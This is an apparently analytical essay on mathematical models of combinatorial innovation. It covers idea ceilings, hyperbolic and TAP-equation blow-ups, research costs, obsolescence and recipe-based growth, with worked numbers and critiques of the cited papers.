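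Han and Magee also looked for signs that science and technology grow together. Among domains whose patents grew exponentially, faster patent growth tended to accompany faster growth in the scientific fields that the patents cited most (correlation 0.617). The link was weak or absent in other domains, and they judged the overall evidence for co-evolution "not strong". They attributed this to the complex connections between science and technology and did not take it as evidence against co-evolution. The average domain cited papers from 36 of the 176 scientific categories in 2010, so growth in any one category may be a poor predictor of growth in any one domain.

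That breadth gives some support to the model's use of a single total for all of science, but it also makes the exchange between science and technology hard to test. If the two grow together, science may be advancing technology, technology may be advancing science, or the same rising budgets may be funding both.

### When science and technology block each other

Basnet and Magee describe science and technology each as a "barrier-breaker" for the other. Science supplies a new effect when technology runs out of combinations, and technology supplies an instrument when scientists run out of things they can observe. Their equations also allow a worse outcome, which Basnet and Magee don't discuss.

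Once the pool reaches its ceiling, understanding must grow by a factor of $R$ to yield the next basic idea. That idea lets the pool double, which doubles the cap on understanding. If $R$ is greater than 2, understanding grows by a larger factor than its cap in every round, so it eventually reaches the cap. From then on, $F_U$ cannot grow until the pool does, and the pool cannot grow until $F_U$ has risen enough to yield another basic idea, so both stop permanently.

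For example, suppose a run starts with five basic ideas, with $Z_F = 100$, $F_U = 5$ and $R = 5$. Understanding can rise fivefold six times, which brings the total to 11 basic ideas and the ceiling to 2,047 ideas. The next basic idea requires $F_U$ to reach 390,625, but the full pool allows only 204,700. With $g = 0.09$, the last basic idea arrives after about 107 years. A larger $Z_F$ delays the halt but does not prevent it.

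Basnet and Magee give no value for $Z_F$. Their halting runs restarted after each stop, so $Z_F$ must have been large enough to keep the cap from blocking science at those points. Still, under the rules as written, every run with a threshold of 3 or 5 would eventually stop for good, including those that started with 20 basic ideas. For thresholds between about 1.7 and 2, the pool would halt repeatedly but never permanently.

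### Does any run pass from halting to steady growth?

Basnet and Magee present the model as an explanation of why progress, after centuries of being slow and halting, became faster and more sustained, beginning in Britain in the late eighteenth century. They say this transition occurs "as technological ideas accumulate" and list it among the known facts that support the model.

None of the nine runs changes from halting to steady growth. Six are steady throughout, two halt repeatedly, and 10B5R goes from steady to halting. The change from halting to steady appears only when comparing runs with different settings, such as 5B5R and 5B1.5R.

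Longer runs would not help, because accumulating ideas is not enough to end a pool's dependence on new basic ideas. With a fixed ratio $R$ and exponentially growing understanding, new basic ideas arrive at regular intervals. If a pool's growth is held up until they arrive now, it will, on average, still be held up a thousand ideas later.

A different version of the threshold could make basic ideas arrive faster and faster. Basnet and Magee mention in a footnote that they get similar results if a new basic idea requires $F_U$ to rise by a fixed amount instead of a fixed ratio. Over a long run, however, the two rules behave very differently, because as understanding grows exponentially, it takes less and less time to rise by the same amount.

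Suppose understanding starts at 5, grows at 0.09 a year and yields a basic idea each time it rises by 100. The new ideas arrive in about years 34, 41, 46 and 49. A pool that starts with five basic ideas would stop at 31 ideas from year 15 to year 34 and pause briefly at 63. After that, the ceiling would rise too fast for the pool to reach it, and growth would be steady. If instruments did not hold science back, this single run would go from halting to sustained growth with no change in its settings. It would illustrate the historical claim much better than the comparison that Basnet and Magee published.

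Under the published ratio rule, halting growth becomes steady only if something outside the model changes. A society cannot enlarge its starting stock later, so either $R$ must fall or understanding must grow faster. Perhaps scientists began to communicate better with craftsmen, or to study effects that were easier to use. Historians have proposed changes of this kind, and in the model one such change could be enough. But a modeller who lowers $R$ in the eighteenth century has assumed that science became more useful then, so the steady growth that follows is not evidence that it did.

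Halting growth can also have other causes. *A Model of Innovation by Purposive Agents Yielding Coevolution of Economic Goods* (Axtell and Casstevens, 2008) simulates people who invent goods by recombination and adopt the ones they value. In single runs, bursts of rapid progress interrupted periods with few successful inventions. This pattern came from chance and from new goods displacing old ones, so slow progress alone does not show that basic ideas have run out.

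Basnet's thesis reports that the performance of permanent magnets has improved exponentially but haltingly. The ceiling does not explain this well, because all domains draw on one pool of basic ideas and a shortage would slow every technology at once. A halt in magnets alone needs a cause specific to magnets.

### Nobody can measure the starting stock

Basnet and Magee acknowledge that the halting runs depend on the starting stock and on $R$. They argue that the first stock of useful ideas must have been small, but concede that "there is no independent means" of assessing it. They also note that scholars dispute how to measure the fitness of a scientific field and who should do it. A historian fitting the model to Britain or China could therefore choose a starting stock and a threshold that produced the observed pattern, and no other data would show that the choice was wrong.

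The definition of a basic idea does allow a rough check of whether early inventors ran short of combinations. Long before the eighteenth century, people used many natural effects, including combustion, fermentation, buoyancy, the lever and the magnetism of a compass needle. Even 30 basic ideas would give a ceiling of more than a billion ideas. Medieval craftsmen had probably come nowhere near a billion operating ideas, so a shortage of untried combinations is unlikely to explain their slow progress. Low success rates or too few attempts would explain it more easily, and in the model those reduce $K$ even without a ceiling.

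Modern patents also suggest that the ceiling is far away. Youn and colleagues found that inventors have patented far fewer combinations of technology codes than are possible. They concluded that once the set of codes is large enough, recombination can continue with few new ones. Good combinations could still be scarce, because a code is not a basic idea and many of the unused combinations are probably worthless.

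Going from 5 basic ideas to 30 raises the ceiling more than thirty-million-fold, so a result that depends on reaching the ceiling may not hold with a larger stock. Basnet and Magee could reply that their small numbers are only a scaled-down illustration, since they chose the settings partly to keep the computation manageable. A simulated stock of five would then represent a larger real stock whose elements combine less freely than the model assumes. That is a reasonable defence of a simple model, but the result may still depend on the scale.

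## Models that try every combination, and why their starting point matters so much

In Basnet and Magee's model, the size of the starting pool of ideas affects when growth first halts but not how fast the pool grows before then. The growth rate is fixed because inventors make one attempt for every two ideas they have, however many combinations are possible. In some other models, inventors try a share of all possible combinations, so the number of attempts grows much faster than the pool. Growth is then faster than exponential, and a few extra ideas at the start can make the rapid phase begin sooner or determine whether it happens at all.

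### Trying a fixed share of all pairs

In Basnet and Magee's main example, inventors try five of the 45 possible pairs of ten ideas, or a ninth. Suppose that inventors kept trying a ninth of all pairs in every step, and that a quarter of attempts still worked. A pool of $N$ ideas would then gain $N(N-1)/72$ ideas per step. The first step would still add 1.25 ideas on average, but after 12 steps the pool would have about 26,000 ideas, compared with 41 under Basnet and Magee's rule.

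In a large pool, $N(N-1)$ is close to $N^2$, so growth is approximately hyperbolic, with $dN/dt = cN^2$ and $c = 1/72$. The pool becomes infinite at time $1/(cN_0)$, called the blow-up time. If the pool starts with ten ideas, the blow-up time is 7.2 steps. In a simulation that adds ideas only at the end of each step, the pool is still finite after this time, though growing very rapidly.

Chance matters most when the pool is small. The physicist Meerson (2025), in *Fluctuations of blowup time in a simple model of a super-Malthusian catastrophe*, studied a version in which every pair of items is equally likely to produce a new one at any moment. If a single pair takes one unit of time on average, a pool of $n$ items waits an average of

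$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)} = \frac{2}{n-1} - \frac{2}{n}$$

for its next item. When these waits are added up from $m$ items onwards, all the terms but one cancel, and the mean time to the explosion is $2/(m-1)$. The equation without chance gives $2/m$. The difference is negligible for 100 items, but for two items chance doubles the expected wait from one unit to two, and half of that is the wait for the third item.

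Chance can delay the explosion more easily than hasten it. By Meerson's formulas, a pool that starts with two items has about a 5 per cent chance of taking more than twice the mean time to explode, but about a 1 in 400 chance of exploding within a quarter of the mean time. Degany, Assaf and Meerson (2026), in *Short-time statistics of extinction and blowup in reaction kinetics*, confirm the formula for unusually early explosions by a second method. By that formula, the chance of an explosion within a tenth of the mean time is a few in a billion.

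### Trying each pair only once

If a model assumes that a fixed share of all pairs produces new ideas, inventors can return to a pair that failed. In *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, the economist Matt Clancy lets them test each pair only once. He starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1 per cent of pairs are viable. The 100 ideas form 4,950 pairs, which yield 49 new ideas. The 149 ideas then form 11,026 pairs, of which inventors have already tested 4,950. The other 6,076 yield 61 more ideas and bring the total to 210.

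Continuing the calculation gives about 320, 600 and 1,900 ideas in the next three periods, and more than 18,000 in the sixth. Clancy notes that growth looks roughly exponential up to period five but is explosive by period six. Inventors would soon lack the money to test every pair, so his example describes only the time before research costs limit growth.

A smaller starting stock would not merely delay this explosion. When a new idea joins a pool of $N$ ideas, inventors can pair it with each of them, and $0.01N$ of those pairs work on average. In a pool of fewer than 100 ideas, each new idea therefore leads to less than one further idea. The first round of pairs can carry the pool past 100, but only if the starting stock is large enough. The pool stops growing if it reaches a size that satisfies

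$$N = N_0 + 0.01\,\frac{N(N-1)}{2},$$

which has a solution only if $N_0$ is 50 or less. On average, then, a society that starts with 50 ideas gets stuck at about 90. One that starts with 60 creeps past 100 and explodes after about 14 periods. Clancy does not make this calculation, but it follows from his assumptions. It also shows how much depends on whether a failed pair deserves another try, for example because better tools have become available.

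### The TAP equation

Inventions can also combine more than two things at once. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. The theory of the adjacent possible (TAP) turns this idea into an equation for the number of items, which may be tools, molecules or ideas. In the form used by Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, it is

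$$N_{t+1} = (1-\mu)N_t + \sum_{i=2}^{N_t}\alpha_i\binom{N_t}{i}.$$

The first term counts the items that survive from one step to the next. The extinction rate $\mu$ is the share that disappears, for example because a tool becomes obsolete. In the sum, $\binom{N_t}{i}$ is the number of possible groups of $i$ items, and $\alpha_i$ is the chance that each group yields a new item in that step. The sum runs from pairs to the group that contains every item. Some versions start at $i=1$, so that a single item can also produce a modified version of itself.

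Researchers have mostly used the equation to describe economies and living things, but *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to the abilities of AI systems.

The simplest version gives every group the same chance $\alpha$, whatever its size. Three items, *a*, *b* and *c*, form four groups: *ab*, *ac*, *bc* and *abc*. If inventors add *d*, there are eleven groups, made up of the original four, the same four with *d* added, and *d* paired with each of the three old items. In general, $N$ items form $2^N - N - 1$ groups, and one more item doubles that number and adds another $N$.

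Each new item at least doubles the number of groups, so each wait for a new item is at most half as long as the one before. If the first wait is $w$, the total cannot exceed $w + w/2 + w/4 + \dots = 2w$, however many items follow. In the extreme case where every group succeeds and nothing disappears, the number of items goes from 2 to 3, 7, 127 and then about $10^{38}$. The number is finite at every step, but in a continuous-time version of the equation it reaches infinity.

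Cortês and colleagues found that the number of starting items greatly affects when the explosion happens. With $\alpha = 10^{-4}$ and no extinction, it takes 7,800 steps starting from two items but only 20 starting from ten. Two items can form only one group of two or more, while ten can form 1,013. The equation allows fractions of an item, which speeds up early growth. If items could only be added whole, the mean time would be about 14,100 steps from two items and still about 20 from ten.

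Two assumptions behind this result are hard to accept for inventions. The first is that inventors can retry the same combination indefinitely. Two items offer only one combination, so the society that starts with two spends most of those thousands of steps retrying it. If each combination got only one try, as in Clancy's example, both pools would usually stall, and an explosion would require about 13 starting items.

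The other doubtful assumption is that large groups succeed as often as small ones. Ten items can form 1,013 groups of two or more, but only 45 of these are pairs. In a pool of 100 items, a typical group contains about 50, and the model gives a device made from 50 randomly chosen items the same chance of working as one made from two.

Cortês and colleagues also ran a version in which larger groups are less likely to succeed. When each additional member made success 100 times less likely, the explosion took 144 steps starting from two items and 25 starting from ten. Starting with ten items instead of two shortened the wait about sixfold, compared with 390-fold when all groups were equally likely to succeed. This penalty is so heavy that almost all the successes in a small pool come from pairs, so the model behaves much like the pair rule.

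### Explosion or extinction

Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, added chance to the TAP equation by letting each group randomly produce a new item at any moment and each item randomly disappear. They proved that the pool must eventually either explode or die out, and that it always explodes if items never disappear.

In the main example, the pool starts with ten items, none disappear, and a group of $i$ items has a success rate of $0.01^i$, so even a single item can produce a new one, at a rate of 0.01. The explosion takes 241.7 steps on average.

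Steel and colleagues report a standard deviation of 12.3 steps, but their formula gives about 27.8. Omitting the multipliers 2, 3, 4 and so on from the formula's series gives the lower figure. The waits for the first two new items are enough to show that 12.3 is too low. They average 9.6 and 8.6 steps, and the standard deviation of random waits of this kind equals the mean, so these two waits alone produce a standard deviation of 12.9. Ten simulated runs had a standard deviation of 11.2, which would be unusually low if the true value is 27.8.

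A later simulation with the same starting stock and success rates fits the higher figure better. *Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model of Technological Evolution* (Hordijk and Kauffman, 2022) describes a run that had 405 goods at step 190 and 1,144 at step 196. The number of goods was about to explode some 45 steps before the mean time, which is nearly four standard deviations early if the standard deviation is 12.3, but fewer than two if it is 27.8. Growth sped up abruptly, from about 2 per cent per step over the first 190 steps to 19 per cent per step over the next six.

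Steel and colleagues then let each item disappear at a rate of 0.01 per step. Seven of ten runs exploded and three died out. Runs that reached about 100 items exploded soon afterwards, but before that a run could still either explode or die out.

A larger starting pool protects against early bad luck. In this model, when items disappear more slowly than single items produce new ones, the pool's chance of dying out is at most $(\mu/\alpha)^{N_0}$. If items disappear half as fast, this upper bound is one in four for a pool that starts with two items and about one in a thousand for a pool that starts with ten.

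Without chance, the starting numbers decide the outcome completely. For the version in which all groups are equally likely to succeed, Cortês and colleagues calculate a critical extinction rate, at which losses exactly cancel gains in the first step:

$$\mu_{\text{critical}} = \frac{\alpha\,(2^{N_0} - N_0 - 1)}{N_0}.$$

The pool shrinks to nothing above this loss rate and explodes below it. With $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, the critical rate is 0.005 per cent per step for a pool of two items and about 1 per cent for a pool of ten, so the larger pool can withstand a loss rate about 200 times as high.

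An extinction rate just below the critical rate does not delay the explosion for long. With two items and $\alpha = 0.01$, the critical rate is 0.005. The explosion takes 85 steps if nothing disappears, 327 at an extinction rate of 0.0049, and 686 at 0.004999. That last rate is within one part in 5,000 of the critical value, yet the explosion takes only about eight times as long as it would with no extinction.

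### An exponential phase that gives little warning

Many new devices are modified versions of a single older one. Cortês and colleagues model this with their two-scale TAP equation, in which single items give rise to new ones far more often than combinations do. In their example, each item produces a new one at a rate of 0.01 per step, while each combination of two or more items does so at a rate of 0.000001.

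At first, nearly all new items come from single items, so the pool grows exponentially at 1 per cent per step. Combinations become the larger source of new items when the pool reaches about 17 items, at around step 210, and the explosion follows almost immediately.

The curve gives very little warning of the explosion. By the model's equation, the pool has ten items about 54 steps before the explosion and is growing by 1.01 per cent per step instead of 1.00. With 12 items, about 36 steps before, the rate is 1.03 per cent. Nobody could detect such small differences in a pool that gains one item every eight or nine steps. Cortês and colleagues conclude that the timing is "essentially impossible to predict" until the explosion has begun. That is true for an observer who has only the curve, but anyone who knew the combinations' success rates could calculate the timing.

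The two-scale equation also produces steady exponential improvement, the pattern that Basnet and Magee set out to explain, but only for a time. Their attempt rule produces it indefinitely. If combinations still contribute very little, past growth alone cannot distinguish the two.

### What doubling the starting stock does

The table compares the effect of starting with 20 items instead of 10 under four rules, assuming no extinction. The exponential model has no blow-up time, so its row gives the time to reach 1,000 ideas.

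| Rule | Steps from 10 items | Steps from 20 items | Effect of doubling the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N/2$ attempts per step, $P = 0.25$ | 39 | 33 | 5.9 steps sooner |
| A ninth of all pairs per step, $P = 0.25$ | 7.2 | 3.6 | Half the wait |
| All groups, success rate $0.01^i$ | 242 | 174 | 67 steps sooner |
| All groups, equal success rate of $10^{-4}$ | 20 | 0.02 | A thousandth of the wait |

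In the exponential model, doubling the starting stock of ideas, $N_0$, means reaching a target one doubling time sooner, whether the target is 1,000 ideas or a million. Under the pair rule, doubling $N_0$ halves the blow-up time, $1/(cN_0)$, when the modeled number of ideas becomes infinite.

When all groups are equally likely to succeed, the effect of adding items depends on the number added, not the percentage increase. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, solved this version in continuous time and found a blow-up time proportional to $2^{-N_0}$, where $N_0$ is the starting number of items. Each extra item at the start halves that time, so ten extra items divide it by about a thousand.

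Steel and colleagues' example also lets every group combine, yet doubling its starting stock shortens the wait by only 28 per cent. While the pool is small, most new items come from single items, and the pool grows by a little over 1 per cent per step. At 1 per cent, doubling takes about 70 steps, close to the 67-step head start in the table. The extreme sensitivity to the starting stock therefore comes from giving large groups the same chance of success as small ones, not merely from allowing them to succeed.

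Without random events, a pool that starts larger in these models stays larger. A pool that grows from ten items to 20 then behaves exactly like one that started with 20, so the starting stock only determines how far along the same curve a society begins. It affects when the explosion happens and, if items can disappear or combinations get only one try, whether the pool takes off at all. The models are therefore sensitive to their starting conditions without being chaotic. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starts soon follow unrelated paths, and either may be ahead at a given moment.

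More complicated behaviour requires something that counteracts growth. In *Reaction Diffusion TAP*, Andrecut (2023) limited the resources available for innovation and found rapid growth, oscillation or collapse, depending on how fast the resources recovered.

### What explosive curves can forecast

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population figures, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

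Such dates depend heavily on when the data end. In an example from the 1960 paper, which Bellina and colleagues repeat, Charlemagne would have put the date 300 years ahead using data up to the year 800, while Napoleon would have put it only 30 years ahead. The same curve run backwards gives a population of one person nearly 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Bellina and colleagues also point out that the infinity appears only when the model treats time and quantities as continuous. Real populations and inventions come in whole numbers, and the simple equations leave out the shortages that would slow growth, so the blow-up date does not tell us when growth will slow.

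Forecasting would be hard even if the model were correct and its parameters were known. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a model of automated AI research in which better software speeds up the search for further improvements. Each improvement multiplies the software's capability by some factor, and improvements arrive at a rate proportional to capability raised to a power $\varepsilon$. Growth is explosive if $\varepsilon$ is positive and exponential if it is zero.

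Li and colleagues prove that the uncertainty about the remaining time remains a fixed proportion of that time, right up to the explosion. In one of their examples, $\varepsilon$ is 0.39 and each improvement doubles capability. The expected remaining time is then always 4.2 times the current average doubling time, with a 90 per cent chance that the actual time is between 2.1 and 7.1 times that doubling time.

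Under the pair rule, by contrast, random delays matter less and less because each new idea is a smaller share of the growing pool. Meerson's model implies that with $N$ items, the standard deviation of the remaining time is roughly $1/\sqrt{3N}$ of its mean, which is 18 per cent with ten items and 6 per cent with 100. Whether an explosion becomes easier to time as it approaches therefore depends on whether single breakthroughs remain large relative to everything that came before.

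Not knowing the parameters is a bigger problem. If $\varepsilon$ could be very close to zero, the explosion could be extremely slow, and Li and colleagues show that the expected wait is then infinite even if an explosion is certain. To illustrate this, they use a published estimate of $r$, where growth is explosive if $r$ is above 1. The estimate's 90 per cent range is 0.73 to 2.09. A probability distribution that matches this range gives a 74 per cent chance of explosive growth. If growth is explosive, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 7 per cent chance that it exceeds ten years. Li and colleagues stress that these numbers are not forecasts.

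An observer could instead wait for signs of acceleration, but these may come late. Li and colleagues imagine someone who knows the initial rate of progress and how much each improvement would speed it up, and who only has to decide whether progress is accelerating or steady, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error either way. If each improvement raises capability by 1 per cent, the decision needs 130 improvements, which take about 6.6 months and leave about ten months before the explosion. If each improvement doubles capability, the decision needs only nine improvements, but these take 17.3 months on average and leave 1.7 months. A real observer would not know the size of the speed-up in advance, and if it could be arbitrarily small, no test based on a fixed number of improvements would be reliable.

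## What slows combinatorial growth: research costs, obsolescence and rarer good ideas

If inventors try a fixed share of all possible combinations, the number of ideas explodes. Yet income per person has grown at a steady rate for about a century, as Clancy points out in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*. One possible reason is that testing so many combinations would cost too much. Old inventions may also fall out of use, and ideas good enough to beat the existing ones may become rarer.

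### When research money is scarcer than ideas

In *Recombinant Growth*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1998) compared invention to an agricultural research station cross-pollinating plant varieties to get better ones. In his model, inventors pair existing ideas and pay to find out which pairs work, much as Thomas Edison tried thousands of materials before he found a filament for his light bulb.

Privileggi (2010), in *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models*, restates Weitzman's equations. Write $A(t)$ for the number of useful ideas and $C_2(A) = A(A-1)/2$ for the number of pairs they form. Inventors test each pair only once, so the candidates in each period are the pairs that include at least one new idea:

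$$H(t) = C_2(A(t)) - C_2(A(t-1)).$$

If a share $\pi$ of them work, the pool gains

$$A(t+1) - A(t) = \pi H(t).$$

With a constant $\pi$, the percentage growth rate can keep rising. In Clancy's example, $\pi$ stays at 0.01, and the number of ideas starts at 100 and explodes by period six.

Weitzman then makes success depend on money. If researchers divide a budget $J$ equally among the candidates, each gets $J/H$, and the number of new ideas is

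$$\Delta A = H\,\pi(J/H).$$

Spending more on each pair of ideas raises the chance of success, but with diminishing returns. Suppose, for illustration, that at most 1 per cent of pairs can succeed and that spending $x$ units on each pair achieves a fraction $x/(1+x)$ of that maximum. A budget of 1,000 units then yields on average 0.9 successful ideas from 100 pairs, 5 from 1,000, 9 from 10,000 and almost exactly 10 from a million. Doubling the budget raises the yield by only about 5 per cent when there are 100 pairs, but nearly doubles it when there are a million. At that point, adding more pairs without raising the budget has almost no effect on the yield.

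A shortage of ideas can change abruptly into a shortage of money. Clancy supposes that each test costs $1 million, so the entire US output of 2020, $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests. That would cover the roughly 1.6 million new pairs in period five of his example, but not the 153 million in period six. Making tests ten times cheaper would postpone the shortage by only one period, because period seven would bring more than a trillion new pairs.

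Once pairs are plentiful, each useful idea costs a fixed amount, $1/\pi'(0)$, where $\pi'(0)$ is the slope of the success probability at very low spending. In the illustration this is 100 units. Weitzman assumes that society spends a constant share $s$ of its output on research and another share $s_k$ on new capital, such as machinery. Output is $F(K,A)$, where $K$ is the stock of capital, and it doubles if capital and ideas both double. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, give his long-run growth rate, which for a workforce of size one is

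$$g = F\big(s_k,\; s\,\pi'(0)\big).$$

Each year capital $K$ grows by $s_kY$ and the pool of ideas $A$ grows by $s\pi'(0)Y$, where $Y$ is output. If all three grow at rate $g$, then $K = s_kY/g$ and $A = s\pi'(0)Y/g$. Substituting these into $Y = F(K,A)$ gives the formula.

The number of possible pairs does not appear in the formula, so combining three ideas at a time instead of two would leave long-run growth unchanged. Doubling the research share, however, raises growth by 59 per cent if output is $K^{1/3}A^{2/3}$.

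In Weitzman's model, ideas raise output, and a constant share of that output funds more attempts to combine ideas. Basnet and Magee left out this link.

### When costs per idea rise or fall

The fixed cost per idea depends on how well very cheap tests work. If the success probability were proportional to the square root of spending per pair, researchers could double their yield by spreading the same budget over four times as many pairs. The growing surplus of pairs would keep making ideas cheaper, and growth would be explosive despite the limited budget. Privileggi rules this out by assuming $\pi'(0)$ is finite.

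Costs can also change as ideas become more complicated or as research methods improve. According to Clancy, Weitzman found that growth can halt if ideas become harder to combine and matter enough for output, while it can become infinite if they become easier to combine. A simplified version of the model shows how. Let output equal the number of ideas, and let each new idea cost $cA^{\theta}$. Then

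$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{s}{c}\,A^{1-\theta}.$$

If $\theta$ is zero, the pool of ideas grows exponentially. If $\theta$ is negative, the pool becomes infinite in finite time. If $\theta$ is positive, ideas keep accumulating, but the percentage growth rate falls towards zero. With $\theta = 0.5$, for example, the rate halves each time the pool quadruples.

Growth can also stop because research is not worth its cost. Tsur and Zemel replace Weitzman's fixed research share with one that a planner chooses to maximise people's welfare over time. Lasting growth then requires enough starting capital and a long-run return on capital above the rate at which people discount the future. An economy that starts with capital below a certain threshold stagnates. *Takeoff vs. Stagnation in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models* (Privileggi, 2013) estimates this threshold numerically. Some economies just below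 it would put all their income into research for a while, run down their capital and then give up research.

A small pool makes this worse because there are few pairs to try and researchers must spend heavily on each. In the earlier illustration, a new idea costs about 200 units when the pool has 200 ideas, twice as much as in a very large pool. With fewer than about 100 ideas, no amount of spending can keep the process going, for the same reason small pools stall in Clancy's example.

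The amount of training that research requires can also rise. Benjamin Jones (2022), in *Human Capital and Innovation*, argues that as knowledge accumulates, new researchers must study for longer or specialise more narrowly. The age at which inventors obtain their first patent has risen, and those who work alone have become less likely to switch fields between patents. Physics in the early twentieth century was an exception. While quantum mechanics was changing the foundations of the subject, physicists completed their doctorates and made their great discoveries at younger ages. Research may therefore require less training when old knowledge goes out of date, since newcomers have less to learn.

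### When old inventions stop being useful

Obsolescence also slows combinatorial growth, because it leaves inventors with fewer things to combine. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016), in *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, study this effect alone, using a model with no search or research spending. Inventions combine in groups of $k$ at a given rate, and older inventions take part less often. An invention's age is the number of inventions made after it, not the number of years since it was made.

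In one version, an invention of age $a$ has weight $a^{-\gamma}$, so a higher $\gamma$ means faster ageing. With $\gamma = 0.5$, an invention of age 100 counts a tenth as much as one of age 1. If $\gamma$ is below 1, the weights of all $N$ inventions add up to $N^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$. This is the usable pool, and new inventions appear at a rate proportional to its $k$th power:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{\mu}{(1-\gamma)^k}\,N^{k(1-\gamma)},$$

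where $\mu$ sets the overall rate. The number of inventions explodes at a finite date if $k(1-\gamma)$ exceeds 1. With pairs, this means that $\gamma$ must be below 0.5. With groups of four, an explosion occurs at any $\gamma$ below 0.75, because larger groups compensate for faster ageing.

Growth is exponential only if $k(1-\gamma)$ is exactly 1. If inventors combine pairs, growth eventually explodes when $\gamma$ is 0.45, while the percentage growth rate falls when $\gamma$ is 0.55. This kind of ageing can prevent an explosion, but it explains a century of steady growth only if something keeps $\gamma$ very close to the critical value.

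Solé and colleagues also let the weight fall exponentially, as $e^{-\gamma a}$. The usable pool then never exceeds $1/\gamma$, however many inventions exist. For pairs,

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{\mu}{\gamma^2}\left(1-e^{-\gamma N}\right)^2.$$

While $N$ is small, this nearly matches the hyperbolic pair rule. When $N$ is large, the bracket approaches 1 and the number of inventions grows linearly.

In one example, $\gamma$ is two in a million, so the usable pool cannot exceed 500,000 inventions. The example starts with 5,000 inventions. At time 250, when the early curve would reach infinity if extended, the equation gives only about 144,000. By time 270 there are about two million, and the total is growing by almost 200,000 per unit of time, close to its maximum rate.

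This result depends on measuring age in inventions. Suppose instead that each invention loses a fixed percentage $\delta$ of its weight every year. The usable pool $U$ then follows

$$\frac{dU}{dt} = \mu U^2 - \delta U,$$

which explodes if $U$ starts above $\delta/\mu$ and shrinks if it starts below. Ageing by the calendar cannot stop an explosion that is already under way, because nearly all inventions are then only a few years old. Counting later inventions makes sense if new devices displace old ones. Years are a better measure if old methods disappear because the people who knew them retire or die.

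### When better ideas become rarer

Counting inventions ignores differences in their quality. As Clancy notes, the light bulb was valuable mainly because it gave better light than a candle. Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, therefore measures progress by the best idea found so far. He compares ideas to recipes that can include or leave out any of $N$ ingredients, which gives $2^N$ recipes, the same count that sets the ceiling in Basnet and Magee's model. Each recipe's productivity is an independent random draw from one unchanging distribution, and people use only the best recipe.

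Suppose the draws come from an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so the chance that a recipe's productivity exceeds $x$ is $e^{-x}$. Among $K$ recipes, an average of $Ke^{-x}$ exceed $x$. The best is likely to be near the value of $x$ at which this number falls to one, so

$$Z \approx \ln K = \ln 2^N = 0.69\,N.$$

The exact average is about 0.58 higher. The number of recipes grows very rapidly, but the best recipe improves only in proportion to the number of ingredients.

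| Ingredients ($N$) | Recipes ($2^N$) | Average productivity of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 1 million | 14.4 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 28.3 |
| 80 | 1.2 trillion trillion | 56.0 |

Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes. The chance that the next recipe beats the best of $K$ earlier ones is about $1/K$, so a doubling produces about 0.69 new records on average, however large $K$ is. If recipes' productivities are drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, each record beats the last by 1 on average, so the improvement falls from 10 per cent when productivity is 10 to 2 per cent when it is 50.

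Productivity therefore grows exponentially only if the number of ingredients does. In Charles Jones's model, researchers add ingredients, and the number of researchers grows with the population. In the simplest case, each researcher adds the same number of ingredients every year, so if the number of researchers grows by 2 per cent a year, ingredients and productivity eventually do too. If the number of researchers stayed constant, productivity would rise only linearly. Exponential growth also depends on growing effort in Basnet and Magee's model.

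Growth also depends on how productivity is distributed. If it follows a normal distribution, the same 2 per cent growth in ingredients gives 1 per cent growth in productivity. Clancy considers a normal distribution plausible because it arises when many separate influences average out. But if those influences multiply, the logarithm of productivity is normally distributed instead, and Charles Jones calculates that growth then accelerates without limit. Jones shows that many familiar distributions give steady growth, but not that real inventions follow one of them.

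Charles Jones tests the combinatorial model against an earlier one by the economist Samuel Kortum, in which very good ideas are more common and each record is a fixed percentage better than the last. In Kortum's model, a constant flow of improvements is enough for exponential growth. This seemed to fit patent data, since US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. But Jones reports that they received 186,000 in 2019, and growth had not sped up to match. Changes in patent law may explain part of the rise, so he also looks at breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones. Their annual number rose more than 20-fold over the twentieth century.

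These figures are evidence against Kortum's version, but Weitzman's model also predicts a growing number of useful ideas. The timing also fits Charles Jones's model poorly, because breakthrough patents were relatively stable from 1950 to 1980, when his model required more and more improvements to keep growth steady. Jones suggests that long, variable delays and measurement problems may explain the mismatch.

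### Who sorts through the recipes?

In Charles Jones's model, assessing a recipe takes no effort beyond adding the ingredient that makes it possible. If there are already 80 ingredients, adding one more creates 1.2 trillion trillion new recipes. Checking them at a billion a second would take about 38 million years.

Clancy points out that growth slows if testing each recipe takes resources. If the productivity of recipes is normally distributed, researchers must try about two to beat a productivity of 0, six to beat 1 and more than three million to beat 5. Research budgets cannot keep up with such an increase. If productivity is exponentially distributed and the total number of recipes tested rises by 4 per cent a year, productivity rises by 0.04 every year. Going from 10 to 20 then takes 250 years, and the annual growth rate falls from 0.4 to 0.2 per cent. If instead the number of ingredients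 grew by 4 per cent a year and testing took no resources, productivity would double in about 17 years.

Clancy hopes that very good ideas are common enough for growth to fund the search for them. In Kortum's setup, the best of $K$ draws rises as $K^{1/\beta}$, where a lower $\beta$ means that exceptional ideas are more common. If a constant workforce spends a fixed share of its output on draws, $dK/dt$ is proportional to $K^{1/\beta}$. Growth is exponential if $\beta$ is 1 and explosive if it is lower. Both cases are demanding because they require a distribution so dominated by rare successes that its average is infinite.

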